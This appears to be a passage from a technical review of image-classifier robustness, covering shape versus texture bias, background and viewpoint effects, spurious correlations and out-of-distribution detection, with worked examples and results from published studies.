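The shuffling results are compatible with a strategy like a BagNet's. A 6 × 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel picture into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of 33-pixel patches fit inside one piece, compared with about 44% for a 3 × 3 grid. A network that used details of this size and ignored their arrangement would therefore do far worse on the finer grid, as the basic ResNet-50 did. This result shows that the ResNet-50 needs intact details, but not that it recognises the form of the whole object.

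### Two replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the damage. They measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed features separates the 16 categories, before and after an alteration. If J is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, their index of damage is

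SDI = 1 - J_altered / J_original

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the index is 0.4. The team reduced texture by blurring the picture and disrupted shape by bending it along a grid, each at many strengths. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

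But Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the way they compared them. At their example settings, even before they matched the damage, four of the five networks did worse on blurred pictures than on bent ones. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64.1% of its accuracy with blur and 72.3% with bending. The new alterations must therefore explain at least part of the reversal. Blur also softens the edges that Burgert and colleagues tried to preserve, while bending leaves the parts of an object connected and in the same order. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and reference features they used.

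Transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks in these tests, especially under strong distortion. At the example settings, the five transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy with blur and 84.2% with bending, compared with 68.3% and 72.3% for the convolutional networks. The version of CLIP tested kept 85.2% with blur and 85.9% with bending.

Kim and colleagues instead showed networks one cue at a time. They used ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. They scored each picture as one divided by the correct class's rank among the network's answers, so first place scores 1 and fourth place scores 0.25. A network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. Unlike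 shape bias, these scores can show that a network is good or bad at both.

Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The even split partly reflects the design, because the team chose pictures in which people and networks could recognise both the shape and the texture, so it doesn't show how much each cue matters in an ordinary photograph. The differences between models are more informative. Three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to CLIP, all significantly favoured shape, and so did the tested versions of DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from images without labels. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

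### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) directly measures whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, which none of the tests above does. It uses pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

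The pictures come from an image generator that starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. At every step, the generator calculates one correction that makes the picture more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged pieces more like an elephant, then applies both. The finished pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of picture pairs in which a network classifies both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that detected only which pieces were present would give both pictures the same label, so it would score zero. A network also can't pass a pair just by ignoring texture.

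| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, an image-text model | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The label-trained ViT and SigLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet SigLIP passed more than three times as many pairs. The set appears to have 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two categories, so each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the two models. Of the 86 models tested, the best approached the human score, while BagNets were close to chance.

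Stylised training raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on this score. That supports the suspicion that shape bias rose largely because the model ignored texture. The stylised ResNet-50 did much better than BagNet-33 on stylised pictures, so it must still have learned something that BagNet-33 had not. It may use parts wider than 33 pixels but smaller than a whole object. Anagram pieces are 64 pixels wide, so many such parts would fit inside one piece and be the same in both pictures.

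Doshi and colleagues also controlled which patches could exchange information inside the transformers. When they restricted each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to its nearest neighbours, the score dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they allowed only more distant patches. Restricting patches to their nearest neighbours had a smaller effect on the label-trained ViT. DINOv2's success on the anagrams therefore depends on combining information from distant parts of the picture.

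The low scores are harder to interpret because the anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background. This style may be unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, whereas SigLIP learned from a huge collection of web images. One could check this by counting the pairs in which a network gets exactly one picture right. A large number would indicate that the network can recognize objects in this style but fails on the arrangement.

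### Which networks use the overall form

The best evidence that any network uses the overall form of objects comes from DINOv2 and image-text models such as SigLIP, which succeed where the pieces alone cannot give both answers. The experiment on distant patches also suggests how DINOv2 does this. CLIP's results in the suppression test are similar to people's, but that is weaker evidence. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid were out of order, so a large intact part is often enough to recognise an object. Two systems can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

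The evidence suggests that convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training rely mostly on local details, whether called texture or local shape. Deeper networks combine distant parts to some extent, and the label-trained ViT scored well above chance on the anagrams. These convolutional networks seem to use overall form less than people do, but the original claim that they recognise texture and people recognise shape was too simple.

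Overall shape would help a network distinguish the leopard-print sofa from a leopard, because their outlines are very different. It would help less with a moped and a motor scooter, whose outlines can be similar and which may differ mainly in a small part such as the pedals. A network needs local detail to tell those apart, so relying on local detail is not always a fault.

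## Experiments on background, companion objects and viewpoint

A classifier can predict an object's label from its surroundings as well as its shape and texture, since polar bears usually stand on snow and a keyboard often has a mouse beside it. Viewpoint also matters because photographers tend to choose typical views, so training images show many cars from the side and few from underneath. Two popular stories illustrate the problem, but only one has a known source.

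### The sheep and the tanks

In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018), Janelle Shane, a scientist who writes about machine learning, describes giving landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's captioning and tagging service. It reported sheep on green hillsides that had none. It also mislabeled real sheep in unusual settings, calling them cats when they were indoors and dogs when they were on leashes. Shane suspects that the network had learned to apply "sheep" to treeless, grassy landscapes.

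Her account is first-hand, but it collects striking mistakes and gives no error rate. She also used a second captioning system for many of her examples. A sheep in someone's arms differs from one on a hillside in posture and visible parts as well as background, so the pictures don't show which change mattered.

The second story is about a neural network that the army supposedly trained to find tanks. In the story, the network seemed to work perfectly, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so the network had learned the weather. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source. The versions disagree about whether the tanks appeared in sunshine or under cloud, and in some the network learned the time of day or how a laboratory had developed the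 film. Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The research Fredkin asked about had used a training set designed to avoid the problem.

Branwen also corrects a similar story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. That network existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly in 2016 to see whether people would notice.

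### The same animals at new sites

Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each one stays in place, so its photographs have nearly the same background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used this to test whether a classifier could recognise familiar animals in unfamiliar places. They used 57,868 photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs from ten of the sites, then tested it on photographs from other days at those ten sites and from nine new sites. The table gives its error rates for 15 classes of animal.

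| | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting the best picture in each burst | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The error rate more than doubled in all three rows. The mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The team estimated that reaching the same error rate at new sites would take about 20 times as many training examples.

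Cropping out the wider scene reduced the gap between old and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, though some of this improvement may come from making small animals larger in the picture. The remaining gap is also hard to attribute to one cause, because cropped pictures still contain some background, and a new site can bring a different camera, angle and lighting. The experiment therefore demonstrates covariate shift in realistic conditions but does not isolate the effect of the background.

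Moving to another region also introduces new species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses there because of both the new backgrounds and the new species. They propose using a general detector to find the animals and then training a classifier on a small set of local labels. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *WildIng* (2026), for example, tests a new model on the 2018 photographs and on others from the Serengeti.

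### Objects on other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled the background directly. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from other pictures of the same class, and others came from a class chosen at random. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference between them measures the effect of a misleading background:

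background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds - accuracy with random-class backgrounds

The table shows the results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on the nine classes only.

| Training | Original pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

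The first network lost 20 points in total, but it lost 14 of them on objects that still had a background from the right class. Without this control, the background's effect would have been overstated. Training on 1,000 classes reduced the gap, but the team found that neither the finer labels nor the larger number of pictures explained much of the reduction.

Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified 40% to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network assign the picture to the background's class. This is a worst-case figure because they tried many backgrounds for each object.

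Training a network on pictures with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures but less accurate on ordinary ones. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones were better at classifying pictures from the background alone, but they also tended to have smaller accuracy gaps. They had apparently learned more about backgrounds, yet the background overrode the object less often.

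Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether accuracy falls gradually as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with a program and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how unrelated an object was to a background, they compared its class with that of the object originally there. They used the weights that a classifier's final layer assigns to each class. If u_i and u_j are the lists of weights for two classes, the distance between them is

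D = 1 - (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so classes with similar weights are close together. The team rescaled the distances and averaged them over ten networks.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest backgrounds to the farthest. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, so newer designs and training on captions have not removed the effect. But Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes. The overall pattern also changed when they measured distance by the classes' positions in WordNet, so the decline follows similarities that networks learn from images, which need not match similarities in meaning.

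### Photographs chosen to mislead CLIP

CLIP did well on older sets of unusual photographs, but researchers had designed most of those sets around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a set around CLIP's weaknesses. They downloaded animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and looked for animals that one CLIP-style model recognised much better on some backgrounds than on others. The resulting set, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, each shown on an easy background and a hard one, such as snow and grass for polar bears.

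| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used for selection | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | Filtered web images (DFN-5B) | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

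The first row exaggerates the effect, as ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A does, because the mistakes of the model in that row determined which backgrounds counted as hard. The other CLIP models' mistakes were not used this way, but those models may share the first one's weaknesses. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data generally had smaller drops, but more data alone did not reliably help. Two multimodal language models of the time, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, started below 50% on an easier task with 20 possible answers and lost 8 and 10 points.

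Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the cues in this set. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to a collection of misleading cues that included 50 known quirks of particular datasets. Which kind of model looks more robust evidently depends partly on where the test's cues come from.

The ImageNet models also lost accuracy on the hard backgrounds, although nobody had selected the photographs to mislead them. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) object that some of these photographs may be harder for reasons other than the background. They suggest that pose may explain the flamingo errors, since flamingos photographed against the sky are usually flying and those photographed against water are usually standing.

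They also examined which part of each picture led CLIP to its answer. Their method groups similar patches of the picture, blocks one group at a time from contributing to the final features and measures how much the match with the class name weakens. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The team attributed only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. These background errors occurred on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for 1.4 points of the gap. Most of CLIP's errors were confusions between similar animals.

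This analysis may miss an important effect of the background. Suppose a polar bear's body gives slightly more evidence for "brown bear" than for "ice bear" (ImageNet's name for the polar bear), and snow normally adds enough evidence for "ice bear" to change the result. On grass, the network outputs "brown bear" because of the body, so the method attributes the error to the animal, even though the network would have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

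*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) provides better evidence that something besides the background matters. It isolated the animals from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two of the CLIP models, the gap between easy and hard photographs was then about 10% and 6%, nearly the same as before.

Agarwal and colleagues, however, tested CLIP on the same pictures with different backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach and a kitchen. Average accuracy fell by about 24 points, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. The editing model may also have altered the objects, so the new backgrounds may not explain the whole loss. CLIP does seem to depend on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much.

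### Companion objects

The panel audit attributed 13.8% of a strong network's mistakes to spurious correlation, which can involve companion objects, but did not change any pictures to confirm the cause. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a living room in many different positions, and ran an object detector on each resulting picture.

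In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it reported a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books that the elephant didn't touch, and changed the label of another untouched object from chair to couch.

To see how common such effects were, the team moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They counted a position as affected if the detector's labels and boxes for the original objects no longer matched its earlier output well enough. With a loose standard for matching the boxes, 20.6% of positions were affected. Excluding positions where the pasted object covered more than 20% of any original object reduced this to 6.7%, and excluding all overlap reduced it to 4.5%. Covering part of an object was therefore the main cause, but some effects occurred without any overlap.

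The disturbances may occur partly because a detector has never seen an elephant among books and has learned that the two don't occur together. But they also occurred when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own picture, where the combination of classes wasn't new. The researchers suggest several other causes, including the sharp edges left by cutting and a step in which a detector deletes overlapping boxes. Deleting one box can let another appear, which may start a chain of changes.

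Their most detailed test used an image of a partly visible cat that a detector labeled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the detector's box did not correct the label. Blanking the rest of the box as well, leaving only the cat, changed the label to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The detector's label therefore depended on pixels outside the animal, and even on pixels outside the box.

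Other experiments remove an object and keep its companions. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) proposes covering every object of one class with grey and measuring how often a detector still reports that class. A detector that reports a covered mouse beside a keyboard is inferring the mouse from its surroundings. Bersch and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers, removing the object and filling in the background. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes. Such predictions may be good guesses for someone tagging holiday pictures, but the model has no way to mark them as guesses.

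### Confident answers from a few pixels

Some networks need neither the object nor a recognisable background. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer. Their procedure for small pictures works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and calculate the network's confidence in its original answer.
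2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until few pixels remain, then keep the smallest set found that still gives the required confidence.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and kept only 5% of each picture. The remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024, look like scattered dots to a person. A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on whole pictures. Four people classified such remnants with 19.2% accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%. The researchers call this overinterpretation: a network finds strong evidence for a class where a person would recognise nothing belonging to it.

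On ImageNet, the team used a faster version of the search on the Inception v3 network. On average, 9% of a picture's pixels were enough for the network to reach at least 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the edges. They showed mostly the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and showed pieces of sky for a traffic light.

The search method makes some of these results look more dramatic. It keeps the pixels that preserve the network's classification, so even their positions may carry information about that classification. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remaining pixels, and these networks reached about 95% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. They could have learned partly from the positions of the remaining pixels.

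A comparison with random pixels avoids this problem. ResNet-18s trained and tested on a random 5% of each picture's pixels reached 51% accuracy. Even 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture's pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the label, though less than the selected remnants suggest. A network trained on whole pictures did no better than chance on a random 5%, so the choice of pixels mattered for that network.

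The choice of network used to select the pixels also matters. A second copy of one ResNet-18 classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants correctly. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that networks of the same design can learn different solutions. Even when a set of pixels is sufficient for a network, it may not be the set the network mainly uses when given the whole picture. The result is still hard to reconcile with a robust concept, because a system that required evidence of a frog's body would not classify a few dots as a frog with 99% confidence.

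Sufficient sets were smaller for pictures the networks misclassified than for pictures they classified correctly. Averaging several networks, or randomly deleting pixels during training and testing, made the sets larger. The networks were old convolutional models, so the figures don't describe current models.

### Unusual viewpoints

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2018) tested viewpoint with three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects. A program can rotate such a model to any angle and render it without changing the object's shape, surface or background. This separates the effect of viewpoint from that of background, which the flamingo pictures could not do because pose and background changed together.

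The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the experiment as a form of attack. The attacker uses the network's weights to find a pose that the network misclassifies. Unlike in most adversarial examples, the change can be large. In outline, the search draws the object, calculates how a slight turn would change the network's scores, and turns the object in the direction that favours a wrong class. It repeats these steps until the network's answer changes.

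Such a search can find failures that tests on random photographs would miss, but it can't show how often a network will fail in use. A school bus lying on its side may fool a network every time but rarely appear on a road. Some angles also hide the parts that identify an object. A rider seen from behind may cover both the engine of a motorcycle and the pedals of a bicycle. A wrong answer is evidence against a robust concept only if the picture contains enough information to identify the object, and the simplest way to check is to ask people what it shows.

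People coped well with the unusual rotations in ObjectNet, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people need longer to recognise objects out of context. With enough time, someone looking at an upside-down bicycle can find a wheel first and then work out which way up the frame is. An ordinary classifier processes every picture in the same number of steps. A comparison with people should therefore include brief exposures as well as unlimited ones. If people also failed on brief exposures, the network's errors might come from too little processing for a difficult view rather than from lacking the concept.

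### Why training picks up such cues

A network can have enough information to learn the object and still learn the background first. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land, with equal numbers of each. Before training, a two-class network gives each answer 50%, and its average penalty is 0.69. If it learns only to recognise water, it can give 95% to the class that the background suggests. The average penalty then falls to

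-0.95 ln(0.95) - 0.05 ln(0.05) = 0.20

Using the background removes 71% of the penalty, but it also weakens the pressure to learn anything else. During training, the adjustment to a weight depends on how far the share given to the correct class falls short of 100%. This shortfall starts at 50% for every picture. Once the network uses the background, the shortfall is 5% for the common pictures and 95% for the rare ones (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), an average of 9.5%. The pressure to learn the shape of the bird is therefore less than a fifth of its initial level. Half of the remaining pressure comes from the rare pictures, which a large network may memorise instead.

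This example assumes that water is easier to learn than the bird's shape. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn easy rules first, and sometimes to learn only those. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. One class always had a zero with a car and the other always had a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

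The networks relied on the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random made little difference to accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The digits were the simpler cue and were right every time in training, so the networks could fit the training data without learning the vehicles. In real photographs the background is sometimes misleading, so learning the object as well can reduce training error.

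### Features that are present but underused

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of the birds have the matching background. Researchers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy on the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

CLIP is less accurate when the background doesn't match the bird, even without training on this dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP also favoured the answer "landbird" in general.

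A network that fails on waterbirds on land may still have learned features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on a smaller set in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. This restored much of the accuracy on the rare combinations, using only features the network already had.

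Suppose a network's last layer adds 3 points for a water background and subtracts 3 for a land background. It also adds 2 for a waterbird's shape and subtracts 2 for a landbird's. The network labels the image "waterbird" if the total is positive.

| Picture | Original last layer | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | -3 + 2 = -1 | 2 |
| Landbird on water | 3 - 2 = 1 | -2 |
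| Landbird on land | -3 - 2 = -5 | -2 |

The original layer gets both rare combinations wrong. Retraining it on balanced data leaves the features unchanged but reduces the background's weight to zero, because the background no longer predicts the label. All four answers are then right.

This result complicates the claim that such a network has learned only surface statistics. However, the method requires someone to know which cue is misleading and to collect pictures without it. Networks in these experiments also usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so they may have learned the bird features there rather than from Waterbirds. Features that separate two groups of birds also do not necessarily capture what defines either group. Finally, the method works only when the network has already learned the right features, and ResNet-152 seems to have lacked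 them for many of the objects in ObjectNet.

Bersch and colleagues found similar signs of unused evidence in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The network classifies a picture from a summary of the features of all its patches. The team applied the final layer directly to the patches in 75,000 of their pasted pictures. In some of the pictures that the network misclassified, this gave the correct class for many patches. The correct class was still among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases.

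The team then tested a rule that swaps the first and second answers if their scores are close, the classes are not too similar and the patches supporting the second answer form a tighter cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although the team had chosen the rule's settings using the same pictures. The same rule helped four other transformers. But underused evidence can explain only some of the failures, because most of the accuracy lost on unrelated backgrounds came from other errors, in which few patches pointed to the object at all.

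### When context is good evidence

Using the background is not always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, and that it may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. Suppose mountain bikes outnumber motor scooters by 20 to 1 on forest tracks. A distant shape looks slightly more like a scooter, so that the view alone favours "scooter" by 2 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent for each kind of vehicle, one can combine them by multiplying the odds:

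odds of a mountain bike = 20/1 × 1/2 = 10 to 1

If a forest background favours "mountain bike" over "scooter" by 20 to 1, "mountain bike" is the sensible answer when the object is hard to see, even though it will occasionally be wrong. But if a clear view of the flat platform and small wheels favours "scooter" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for a scooter, and the background has little effect on the answer.

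This suggests that a better test would vary the object's sharpness as well as its background. An experimenter could paste the same scooter into a street and a forest, then blur it by different amounts. If a classifier weighs the evidence well, the forest would change its answer only when the scooter is blurred. A classifier that relies too much on the background would call even the sharp scooter a mountain bike. People can easily recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, which is why Xiao and colleagues think that their networks depended on backgrounds more than people do.

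## Objects that belong to none of the known classes

In most of the experiments on background and viewpoint, the object belonged to one of the classifier's classes, so a correct label was available. If the only classes are moped, motor scooter and mountain bike, no label is correct for a wheelchair. The classifier should reject the picture, but softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the known classes. Even ImageNet's validation photographs contain objects outside its classes, and these accounted for 14.3% of the mistakes in the panel audit.

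Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition both require a system to accept images of known classes and reject the rest. Open-set recognition also requires it to name the known objects correctly. Most methods add a score and a threshold to the classifier without retraining it.

### Scores for accepting or rejecting an image

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they tested a network trained on handwritten digits with other images, its highest probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters. A probability of 90% is therefore no evidence that an image shows a digit. But the probability was usually even higher for real digits, so a high enough threshold could still separate many of them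 from the other images.

A second score uses information that softmax removes. In the example with three classes, scores of 4, 3 and 2 give the same percentages as scores of 1, 0 and -1, although the first set is higher overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this difference, called the energy:

E = -log sum_j exp(z_j)

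The exponentials of 4, 3 and 2 add up to 82.1, so the energy is about -4.4. Those of 1, 0 and -1 add up to 4.1, which gives about -1.4. A system that accepts images with energies below -3 would accept the first image and reject the second. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an image from a known class a top probability of 1.00 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were -11.19 and -7.11.

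Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of known images because it raises the score of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum. However, the training penalty depends only on the percentages, so it is the same for scores of 4, 3 and 2 as for scores of 1, 0 and -1, even though the first set has lower energy. Training may often give known images low energy, but the penalty does not require it.

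Other scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, compares the features with the average for each class and takes account of how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, the distance to class k is

D_k = square root of sum_i ((f_i - m_ki) / s_i)²

where f_i is the image's value for feature i, m_ki is the class average and s_i is the usual spread. Suppose mopeds average 6 on one feature and 5 on another, with spreads of 2 and 0.5. A picture with values of 8 and 5.5 is one spread away on each feature, so its distance is 1.4. A wheelchair with values of 8 and 3 is four spreads away on the second feature, and its distance is 4.1. The system rejects an image if even the nearest class is too far away.

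### Two measures of success

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known image has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. If four known images score 9, 8, 6 and 3 and four unknown ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1, the known image scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 81%. Random scores would give 50%.

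The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance describes a single threshold, the one at which a system accepts 95% of known images. The rate is the share of unknown images that the system also accepts at that threshold. With a rate of 51%, a system given 900 known images and 100 unknown ones would wrongly reject 45 of the known images and wrongly accept 51 of the unknown ones.

Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unknown images, including house numbers, scenes and textures. Using energy instead of the highest softmax probability lowered the average false-positive rate to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. The two measures can differ this much because the false-positive rate depends heavily on the 5% of known images that look least familiar, while AUROC counts all pairs of known and unknown images equally.

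### Test sets that contained known classes

People can easily tell a house number from a CIFAR-10 picture, and a system might do it from simple image statistics. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, as a harder test for ImageNet classifiers. They took the full ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the known classes. From these they selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. One unknown class is Tyrannosaurus rex, which looks somewhat like the known class triceratops.

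This test used a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the share of flagged images that are truly unknown, averaged as the system flags more and more images. Random flagging would score 16.7%, because the test mixes 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 known ones. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, as expected, because the unknown images were selected using its own confident mistakes. But networks that weren't used in the selection also did badly, and the larger of two transformers reached only 24.8%.

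Wrong labels were a more serious problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets and found that many contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test set of supposedly unknown objects | Pictures with a known object | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | A hayfield, although "hay" is a known class |
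| Species | 57.0% | Many kinds of mushroom, although "mushroom" is a known class |
| Textures | 25.6% | A striped pattern that is the coat of a zebra |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | A pickle, which overlaps with "cucumber" |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | A known object in the background |

A detector that accepted 95% of the pictures with known objects and rejected all the others would still have a measured false-positive rate of 54% on Species. Such sets can also favour the weaker of two networks. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently labelled it "orange", which is correct but counted as a failure to reject. A ResNet-50 labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. When the team removed the pictures with known objects, measured false-positive rates fell, in some cases by more than half.

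Bitterwolf and colleagues then made a cleaner set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They checked every picture themselves and left out anything that fitted even one of the names for a known class. For example, they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as unknown, because the names for ImageNet's orangutan class include the plain word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

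The best detector on NINCO combined a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, it still accepted most of the pictures in some of the unknown classes.

| Unknown class | Share accepted | Known class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
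| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

Many people would also mistake the seal for a sea lion, but far fewer would mistake spaghetti bolognese for carbonara.

The team also tested plain black, white and grey images, such as a covered or broken camera might produce. With the convolutional network ConvNeXt, trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted them all as known objects, while one using the highest softmax probability rejected them all. With the transformer that did best on NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector also rejected them all. A score that works well with one network can therefore fail completely with another, even on images that contain no object.

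### New classes or new styles

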